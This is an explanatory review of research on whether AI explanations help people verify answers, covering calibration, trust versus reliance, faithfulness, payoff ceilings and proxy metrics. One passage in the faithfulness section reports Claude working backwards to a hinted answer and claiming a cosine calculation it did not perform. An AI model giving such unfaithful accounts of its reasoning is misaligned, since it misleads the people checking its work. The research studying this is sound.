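# Measuring whether AI explanations help people: calibration, verification speed and trust

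## What explanations are for and what "better" can mean

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. Much of the early work dealt with systems that gave only a verdict, such as a credit decision or an image label, so researchers had to build separate tools to explain it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, readily write out reasons along with their answers, whether or not the answers are right. In a sense broad enough to cover both cases, an explanation is any material accompanying an AI answer that is meant to show why the system gave that answer or why the answer is right. These are different purposes, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

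*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on the psychology of human explanation to list five purposes for which people want explanations: learning from the explainer, examining whether the explainer has understood the matter, teaching the explainer, assigning blame, and persuading. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need for explanations to what they call incompleteness: nobody can write down everything a complex system should get right, so nobody can test for all of it, and a person has to look at the reasons instead. They see no need for explanations where errors have minor consequences or long use has shown that a system works, as in postal-code sorting. By contrast, someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has to decide what to do with it without knowing whether it is right.

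### A solution with one false step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, illustrate their designs with a school problem. A bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. What is its area in square feet? Suppose an AI gives this solution:

1. 10 tiles × 6 inches = 60 inches of width.
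2. 60 inches = 5 feet.
3. 20 tiles × 6 inches = 120 inches of length.
4. 120 inches = 12 feet.
5. 5 feet × 12 feet = 60 square feet.

Step 4 is wrong. The correct length is 10 feet and the correct area is 50 square feet. Step 5 follows correctly from the mistake, and 60 square feet is a believable size for a bathroom, so someone who sees only the answer has no reason to doubt it. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiment on solutions like this one, with nine types of planted mistakes, including unit conversion errors. Participants were asked to do verification, which means checking whether an AI answer, or a step in its reasoning, is correct.

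What the checker has to work with depends on the kind of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | What the checker sees for the tile problem | Does the false step show? |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer only) | "60 square feet" | No |
| Feature highlights | "10", "6-inch" and "20" marked in the question | No |
| Reasoning trace | The model's full working, with any restarts and second thoughts | Usually, somewhere in the text |
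| Summary of the trace | "Converting both sides to feet and multiplying gives 60" | Only if the summary keeps it |
| Post-hoc explanation | An argument for 60, written after the answer | Perhaps |
| Dual explanation | Arguments for 60 and arguments against it | Perhaps, among other objections |
| Structured reasoning output | Separate linked parts, such as the five steps above | Yes, at step 4 |

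Feature highlights come from the older tradition. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to make them. In one, a program deletes or masks the input words one at a time and scores each word by how much the model's output changes. For the tile problem, the three numbers would probably score high whether the model got the sum right or wrong. The highlights would not show the mistake, because they mark only words in the question and the mistake is in the working.

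A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) includes a complete trace for an integral from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model states a symmetry trick, applies it, expresses doubt about it, derives it again, integrates by parts, and then writes several lines about how to format the letter A. A second model's much shorter summary replaces the whole integration with "After performing the necessary calculations", which would hide any mistake in those steps. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also show their users summaries in place of the raw trace.

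For the post-hoc explanations in the same study, another model received the question and the answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Given the tile problem and the number 60, such a model has to find some argument for 60. The dual explanations came from a request for reasons for and against the answer. In the integral example the answer was right, and the case against it consists of mistakes somebody might have made, such as a flipped sign that would lead to option B. A dual explanation contains objections even when the answer is correct, so the reader still has to judge how strong the objections are.

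For structured outputs, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) separates the trace from its representation, the form in which a user sees it. The paper compares forms such as plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of subproblems. Zhou and colleagues add lines of pseudo-code and a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose edges are operations. In a graph of the tile solution, the conversion from 120 inches to 12 feet would have its own edge.

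### Four things an explanation can change

Suppose one checker sees the tile answer with an explanation, and another, in an answer-only condition, sees just the answer. The two may differ in how sure they feel, how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, how long they take, and what they think of the AI. "A better explanation" can mean one that improves any of these, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

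If the checker is 90% confident that 60 is right, a single case can't show whether that confidence is too high, but a long run of cases can. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of someone who keeps reporting 75% confidence and is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a person reports 100% confidence for every correct response and 99% for every incorrect one, which makes their discrimination perfect but their calibration very poor. Conversely, if half the answers in a set are wrong and the checker gives each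 one a 50% chance of being right, the calibration is perfect, but those numbers don't help in deciding which answers to reject.

Poor calibration is also often easier to fix than poor discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which deals with the confidence scores of AI systems, notes that rescaling the scores afterwards can often fix calibration, while improving discrimination typically requires changing the system or its training. Much the same applies to people's judgements. Someone who notices that "99%" always goes with a wrong answer can read it as zero, but if every judgement is 50%, relabelling can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. This is a reason to care more about whether an explanation improves discrimination than about whether it raises or lowers confidence.

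Discrimination also shows in what people accept, if right and wrong answers are counted separately. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. People who also saw a reasoning trace accepted 75% and 54%, and those who saw a dual explanation accepted 68% and 47%. Palod and colleagues call the traces persuasive but not informative, yet the gap between the two rates grew from 6 points to 21 with traces, the same increase as with dual explanations. Traces reduced under-reliance (rejecting right answers) but not over-reliance (accepting wrong ones), while dual explanations reduced both. These results come from 25 people per condition and about a hundred judgements of each kind, so the seven-point drop in accepted wrong answers could easily be chance.

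The percentage of correct verdicts doesn't show any of this, and it also depends on the base rate, the share of AI answers in a study that are wrong. In Palod and colleagues' study, half of the answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave each participant nine false solutions and one true one, so a participant who rejected everything unread would have been right 90% of the time.

Verification time runs from when the material becomes visible until the person commits to a verdict. A checker who gets the one-line summary of the tile solution can finish in a few seconds, because there is hardly anything to check. With the five numbered steps, the same person might need half a minute but find the mistake. The summary is faster to check but leads to worse discrimination between correct and incorrect solutions. Times for right and wrong answers also measure somewhat different work, because a checker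 who spots the false conversion at step 4 can stop there, whereas one who properly accepts a correct solution has to get through every step. A shorter time is an improvement only if the verdicts have not become worse.

People can also prefer a format that they perform worse with. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, 13 of the 50 participants preferred the format that begins with a plan, slightly more than the 11 who preferred plain steps. But participants performed clearly worse with plans. They saw errors in 19% of the correct solutions, against 8% with plain steps, and located the planted error 57% of the time, against 96%.

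### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary is most muddled when it comes to what people think of the AI. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue for distinguishing trust from reliance. Following John Lee and Katrina See (2004), they define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers measure it by questionnaire; one widely used scale has 12 items. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the AI's answer, rejecting it, or changing one's own answer because of it.

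Studies have used "trust" to mean both the attitude people report towards a system and how often they follow its advice. Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies from 2019. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's advice, and reported that explanations raised it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues explained a university admissions algorithm to people, measured trust with a survey, and found no effect. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams measured different things.

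The attitude affects the behaviour, but only loosely. Workload, confidence in one's own ability and the risks of the task also matter. A tired checker who distrusts the AI may accept the tile answer without checking it, while one who trusts it may redo the sum because the tiles are expensive. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Researchers could therefore make mistakes if they predict what people will do from a questionnaire alone, or infer how people feel from what they did. Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" for machines at all, because they think an object cannot betray anyone and people can only rely on it.

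### Faithful to the model, useful to the checker

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, how convincing people find it. Sun treats utility as a further quality, meaning whether the explanation helps users achieve their goals, such as making a more accurate decision. Explanations are often faithful without being useful, or useful without being faithful.

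Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59 internally. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1. This explanation is unfaithful to the model's actual computation, but it is still good for checking the answer, because anyone can follow it column by column and confirm the 95.

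The researchers' own diagrams of the network come closer to the real computation, but they capture only a fraction of it. A person needs a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of tens of words, which is too slow to be a practical way to check a tile sum. Even a complete diagram would show the checker only how the model arrived at 12 feet. To judge whether that answer is right, the checker would still have to know how many inches are in a foot.

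Whether a checker has reason to care about faithfulness seems to depend on whether the steps can be checked. Anthropic's researchers also gave Claude a hard problem with a hint about the answer, and sometimes caught it working backwards, picking intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. If the hint is wrong and every step is shown, at least one step must be wrong, and a patient checker can find the error without knowing that the steps were chosen to fit the hint. In other cases Claude reported having calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. A reader without a calculator cannot redo that step and has to rely on the model's report, so an unfaithful explanation does harm. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying reasons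 for the model's real ones. Because the judge has no calculation to redo, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all.

There is some reason to expect explanations of that kind from language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human approval could work against faithfulness, since it rewards what people find convincing. Nor can readers tell the difference by feel. Palod and colleagues asked their participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the post-hoc explanations, which came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer, and for 57% of the actual traces. (The traces may not be faithful either, but they at least came from the right model.)

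### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Much of the vocabulary for sorting evidence about explanations goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who divided evaluations by how close they come to real use:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users on a real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses. For the tile problem it might be a bathroom fitter about to place an order. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how well explanations written by humans help with the same task.
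- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and an explanation.
- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation uses no people. A formal property stands in for quality, such as how few parts an explanation has.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered the last kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the stand-in was good. They also said that a study's claim should match its type of evaluation, and they left open which stand-ins predict success in which real tasks.

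The terms are still used, but their meanings have shifted somewhat. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses "functionally-grounded" more narrowly than the original definition, to describe tests of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model. It also reports that natural language processing researchers rarely ran evaluations on real tasks, because these are time-consuming and specific to each application.

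The experiments by Palod, Lim, Zhou and their colleagues are all at the middle level, with students or paid volunteers judging exam questions and puzzles. So are most experiments in which people accept or reject answers, state their confidence, look for planted errors or work under time pressure. Automatic scores and calculations of how much an explanation could help in principle involve no people. Observations of actual use come closest to the top level, but they often have no answer key or comparison group. Rating studies, in which people choose the better of two explanations, count as human-grounded even though participants don't have to get anything right. This is because the levels classify studies by who takes part and how real the task is, not by what the researchers measure. A hospital study that asked doctors only whether they liked the explanations would involve real users in a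 real setting, but it would not measure how well the doctors could catch a wrong diagnosis.

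## How much an explanation could help in theory

An experiment may find no benefit from an explanation simply because people had little room to improve. Researchers can calculate beforehand how much room there is.

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time. A user earns 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses 2 for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for rejecting an answer. A user who accepts everything averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.10 points per answer. A user who always knew whether the AI was right would accept only the right answers and average 0.70. An explanation can therefore add at most 0.60 points per answer compared with accepting everything.

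Suppose an explanation leads users to reject 60% of the wrong answers but also 10% of the right ones. Out of every 100 answers, they accept 63 right ones and 12 wrong ones, for an average of 0.63 − 0.24 = 0.39 points per answer. That is 0.29 more than accepting everything, so the explanation helps overall only if the time spent reading and checking it is worth less than 0.29 points. If a point is worth ten minutes of the user's time, the limit is just under three minutes per answer.

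The same explanation can do harm when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accepting everything earns 0.85 points per answer and knowing exactly which answers are right earns 0.95, so an explanation can add at most 0.10. Users who still catch 60% of the errors and reject 10% of the right answers would earn 0.815, less than by accepting everything, because in every 100 answers they reject nearly ten right ones to avoid three wrong ones. But if accepting a wrong answer loses 20 points instead of 2, accepting everything lowers the score on average, and users with the same explanation earn about 0.46 points more per answer than they would by rejecting everything.

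### Comparing real users with an ideal one

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to analyse experiments. It compares participants with an ideal user who has the same information, knows how often each kind of case has each outcome, and always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. Even the ideal user makes mistakes when predicting whether a defendant will be re-arrested, because the defendant's file doesn't settle the answer, whereas the tile problem contains everything needed to find the area.

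Call the ideal user's average payoff R, and the best payoff from a single fixed policy, such as always following the AI, R₀. The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone can gain by telling cases apart. If the participants earn B, their shortfall is R − B. To split it, Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideal user would earn if they had to accept the AI's advice exactly as often as the participants did. Call this Rₘ. Then:

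- **Reliance loss** is (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀), the cost of accepting too often or too rarely.
- **Discrimination loss** is (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀), the cost of accepting the wrong cases.

The users with the explanation accept 75 answers in 100. An ideal user who also accepted 75 would accept all 70 right answers and 5 wrong ones, earning 0.60 points per answer. The users lose 0.10 points by accepting too often and another 0.21 by accepting wrong answers in place of right ones. The table shows these losses in points per answer, before dividing by 0.60.

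| User | Right answers accepted, per 100 | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Payoff | Lost through reliance | Lost through discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Accepts 70% at random | 49 | 21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Uses the explanation | 63 | 12 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Knows which are right | 70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The user who accepts 70% at random has exactly the right acceptance rate and still does worse than someone who accepts everything. An acceptance rate alone therefore says little about how well people use an AI. (In Guo and colleagues' own version, people first answer the question themselves, and "rejecting" means keeping that answer. Reliance is then the share of disagreements in which they switch to the AI's answer.)

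Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean accepting the AI's advice too often overall. Most researchers use it to mean accepting advice that turns out to be wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) still use it this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 studies. Fok and Weld (2023) object to that usage in *In Search of Verifiability*. In their example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. The objection is weaker for the tile problem, where a careful checker can find the mistake.

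Separating how often people accept AI advice from which advice they accept can change how researchers interpret an experiment. Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and found that adding explanations didn't improve overall performance. Explanations helped when the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did accept the advice too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice in the wrong cases, so making people generally more suspicious of the AI would not have helped much.

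Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have done little better than someone who always followed it. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

These ceilings are estimates and may be too high, because they are calculated from the experiment's own data. When every hotel review is different, the ideal user in the calculation can in effect memorise the answers. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which makes memorising harder, and reached the same conclusions.

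### Why an ideal user needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that if a program computes an explanation from the question and the AI's answer, an ideal user who already has both gains nothing from it, because they could work out everything in it themselves. In the tile problem, the ideal user would have found 50 square feet before reading the first step.

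An explanation can therefore help real people only when they fail to use information they already have. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two such failures. Some people perceive the facts imprecisely, and an explanation can help by making the relevant pattern easier to see. Others form the right beliefs but don't choose the best action. The proof doesn't cover an AI that finds a document and quotes a passage the user has never seen, because the passage is new information.

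They recommend calculating how much the available information could improve decisions, then how much of it people already use without the explanation, before measuring the explanation's effect in a randomised experiment. They applied this method to two earlier studies. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In a task about whether book and beer reviews were positive, most of the explanations contained almost no information that people weren't already using, and the effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot without explanations.

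However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy by 7 points, even though random highlights can't indicate whether a review is fake. In Lai and Tan's original results, people also accepted the AI's advice more often with random highlights than without, and since the AI was better than they were, this alone would make them more accurate. Much of the benefit from the real highlights may have come from the same effect. In the payoff example too, someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones earns more by accepting all of them (0.10) than by accepting a random 70% (0.07).

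### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If the AI's answer is only that a way through exists, a person must either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

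By contrast, suppose an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases behind its answer. The phrases may be positive, but the reviewer could have gone on to call the film terrible. To find out, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task. The same highlighting works well for a question about where Einstein was born, if it marks the words "born in Ulm" in a reliable source.

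An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and classify the other images themselves, which raises their accuracy to 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't allow verification, and people with AI help didn't outperform the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanations did allow verification, and people with AI help outperformed both. In the remaining three, people with AI help outperformed both even though the explanations didn't allow verification. Fok and Weld don't credit the explanations for this, because people who saw only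 the AI's answers and confidence scores also outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the studies' results had been published.

Fok and Weld's variations on the maze show that the details of the task also matter. A path that hits a wall proves that this route fails, but not that there is no other way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, an explanation would have to show the shortest path to each of them to prove the answer. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so an explanation that shows 90% of a path could still help by leaving less to check.

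The best counterexample is an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Two of the six facts about each house were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them, but one of the AIs tested did use them. Some participants saw how many dollars each feature added to or took off that AI's estimate. Others also saw highlights on the features through which the AI could add most to what people already knew. With the highlights, people's average error fell by 6.9 percentage points from their first guesses, compared with 5.9 with the dollar amounts alone and 6.0 with no explanation. People can't use a highlight on "Feature Y" to verify the AI's estimate, but they can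 use it to see when the AI has something to add.

Fok and Weld could reply that this experiment measured improvement over people's own guesses, not whether people also beat the AI. The researchers had also designed the task so that the AI would know something people didn't. Still, Guo, Ustun and Hullman seem right that an explanation can help people decide when to rely on an AI without letting them verify its answer. Fok and Weld themselves accept such a case, in which an AI bases a lung cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. The doctor learns that the reasoning is bad, but the diagnosis may still be correct. If every clue about reliability counts as partial verification, Fok and Weld's claim becomes almost impossible to refute. It is more useful as a claim about which explanations help most, and it is probably right for single answers with a definite solution.

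### When checking is worth the effort

Being able to verify an answer doesn't help someone who doesn't check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, following the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people little reason to check. If this is right, explanations should reduce over-reliance (accepting the AI's wrong answers) when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to follow, or a correct answer is worth more.

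They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, the AI also showed its path to the exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | Maze size; suggestion alone or with a highlighted path | The path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
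| 2 (340, half of them from study 1) | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | Less over-reliance with the highlighted path |
| 3 (286, all but 31 from earlier studies) | How obvious the path made an error | Over-reliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 (114) | Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
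| 5 (76) | How much reward people would give up for an explanation | More for harder mazes and for highlighted paths |

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to help in the medium mazes too, but it didn't. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. This is plausible, but the theory gives no way to tell in advance how hard a maze must be. The zero in study 3 comes from only 15 people, in a study with no hypotheses fixed beforehand. Written directions were no better than no explanation, even though they described the same path as the highlights.

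Some of these results could have a simpler cause than people weighing effort against reward. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, people without a highlighted path may be unable to find the way out. The bonus study is the best evidence that choice matters, because the same people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. People checking the mazes also had an unusual advantage, since every wrong suggestion came with a visible error. A language model can give a wrong answer with an argument whose flaw is much harder to see. Outside the laboratory, a quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they decide whether to check based on the consequences of a mistake.

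*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how long a person should check an AI draft to minimise the total time lost. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, k the average number of minutes needed to find an error when there is one, r the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes lost later if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above a threshold t = k / (c − r). Above the threshold, the best checking time is k × ln(q / t).

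With k = 5, r = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the person should check each one for about 12 minutes, and will miss an error in 0.85% of drafts. Surprisingly, this last figure doesn't depend on q. A more accurate AI shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the missed errors, until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. With an explanation that halves the time needed to find an error, the person should check each draft for about 8 minutes, and will miss an error in only 0.42% of drafts.

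An explanation could also save checking time by making people trust a draft too much. Suppose it convinces the person that errors are ten times rarer than they are, without making them any easier to find. The person checks for less than a minute and misses errors in 8.5% of drafts. Judged by checking time alone, this looks like an even bigger improvement, but total time rises by about 33 minutes per draft once somebody has dealt with the missed errors. Lijo's formulas assume at most one important error per draft and a constant chance per minute of finding it. Changing the second assumption alters the numbers, but too much trust still leads to less checking and no fewer missed errors. Lijo has tested the predictions only on AI reviewers, so they are not evidence of how people behave.

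### What people do with the information

These calculations cannot show whether real users will extract the information an explanation contains. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges that its measure describes what an ideal decision-maker could gain. Real users often gain much less. Guo, Wu and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements still captured only about 30%.

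People also don't necessarily check the answers that most need it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a language model's answers without uncertainty information didn't check the wrong ones significantly more or less than the right ones. In one version with uncertainty information, people averaged 0.34 web searches per wrong answer and 0.16 per right one. The information directed their checking towards the errors, but many wrong answers still went unsearched.

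The value of the explanation in the payoff example depends on two assumed numbers, the 60% of errors that users catch and the 10% of right answers they reject. Neither can be determined from the explanation alone. One person may follow the five steps of the tile solution and notice that 120 inches isn't 12 feet, while another may see careful working and accept the answer. If users caught only 20% of the errors and still rejected 10% of the right answers, the gain would fall from 0.29 points to 0.05, and even half a minute of reading would cancel it out.

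## Scores and ratings that stand in for performance

To measure how many errors people catch with an explanation, a researcher has to give them answers to check and know in advance which are wrong. Many researchers choose something easier to measure. They compute a score from the explanation itself, have a language model grade it, ask people to predict what the AI will say, or ask them what they think of the system. These can be worth knowing, but none of them measures how well people judge the AI's answers.

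### Computed scores

The most widely used computed scores measure faithfulness, which researchers in this area often call correctness. Two methods are common for explanations that highlight inputs. One removes the highlighted inputs and records how much the model's output changes, on the assumption that removing the important ones will change it most. The other uses artificial data built around a feature that decides the answer, and measures how much of the highlighting falls on that feature. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

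A higher score is supposed to mean that people will understand the AI better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people. They generated randomly jagged curves and hid a small peak or valley in each. A simulated AI put curves with a hidden peak in class A and those with a hidden valley in class B. A heatmap marked the part of the curve behind the AI's decision, but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley. One group saw the heatmap in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's class for 20 more without feedback.

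| Heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Baer and colleagues found no significant improvement in people's predictions when the score rose from 55% to 70%, and their data rule out a gain of 10 points or more, even though a new explanation method that raised the score that much would look like clear progress in a research paper. Raising the score from 70% to 100% improved predictions by about 15 points. It is unclear whether the last step from 85% to 100% matters, because the estimated gain of 7 points has a margin of error of about 8 points.

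When the heatmap was in the right place, and so had a perfect score, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, but many of the others stayed close to chance. The simulated AI never made a mistake and every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps help people catch wrong answers or whether a heatmap is better than none.

### Language models as judges

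Computed scores cover narrow technical properties, and human raters are slow and expensive. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and trust calibration. The model played the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.69, where 1 would mean that both ranked everything in the same order. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend such ratings for comparing explanation methods, but not as a direct substitute for human assessments.

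The correlation is fairly high, but it is with other ratings. Trust calibration shows the problem best. It is the match between how much people trust an AI and how much the AI deserves it. Measuring it requires data on both people's trust and the AI's record, so neither a person nor a model can judge it just by reading an explanation.

People's and models' ratings may also agree because both are biased toward longer explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), ratings correlated with length at 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models, though some of the longer explanations may have been better. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three model judges with a user study and found no significant correlation for any of them. Two of the judges agreed closely on which explanations were trustworthy (0.86), while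 the third agreed with neither. The comparison with people probably rested on only a few items, since even a correlation of 0.50 wasn't significant.

A model judge's usefulness seems to depend heavily on the question it gets. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations that 20 language models wrote for people whose requests a rule system had denied. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The model's explanation mentions only the assets. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the home will still disqualify it.

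Because the rules were explicit, Arunkumar V could calculate exactly which explanations would help. Among denials with several possible reasons, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete, true reason would still have left the person without a way to succeed. Model judges asked whether the reasons were correct approved nearly every explanation. A strong judge asked whether acting on the explanation would work could distinguish the useful ones from the useless ones. Researchers should therefore ask model judges about the outcome they care about, although most AI answers don't come with rules for checking the judge.

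#### High marks without better decisions

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of explanation that had already done well in such gradings, scoring between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 in an earlier study. A program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned its figures into a short text about which inputs had raised or lowered the forecast. The new study collected 2,730 judgements across five tasks. The readers were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people without technical training.

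| Task for the reader | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 42% | 39% |
| The same task, with a text about the wrong week as a control | 45% | 48% (wrong week: 46%) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when the inputs change | 53% | 58% |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after five worked examples | 36% | 40% |
| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted data | 30% | 15% |

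The differences in the first four tasks could easily be chance, but the margins of error are wide enough that the texts could still have had a moderate benefit. The fifth result is clearer. In that task, the researchers had altered the household's past consumption so that it was far too low for winter or far too high for summer. The texts accurately described how the program had used these numbers but didn't point out that the numbers made no sense.

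The same task also included normal data, for which readers correctly called 95% of the forecasts reliable without the text and 98% with it. For the corrupted data, they wrongly called 70% reliable without the text and 85% with it. Although the text was a faithful and well-written explanation, it made readers worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones, because it increased acceptance of the bad ones much more. The gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 25 points to 13.

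Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one about the wrong week. The increase with the wrong text fell just short of significance. People might also respond differently from the two models tested. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would impress people even more easily, but they didn't test any people.

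### Predicting what the AI will say

The participants in the heatmap experiment had to predict the AI's decisions, a task that researchers call forward simulation. One advantage of this task is that it has a correct answer. Baer and colleagues defend it as a minimum requirement because an explanation that doesn't help people predict an AI in a simple, controlled task probably won't help them make decisions with the AI either. But people can predict an AI's decisions without understanding them. Of the 23 participants who predicted at least 80% of the decisions when shown correct heatmaps, only 12 could say what the AI based them on.

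A more basic difficulty is that a checker can predict perfectly what an AI will answer without knowing whether the answer is right. Written reasoning can also make the prediction trivial. Anyone who reads "5 feet × 12 feet" in the tile solution can predict that the AI will answer 60 without noticing that 12 should be 10. A researcher could instead ask what the AI would answer to a changed question, as Lukassen and colleagues did in their third task, but this still measures knowledge of the AI rather than of the correct answer.

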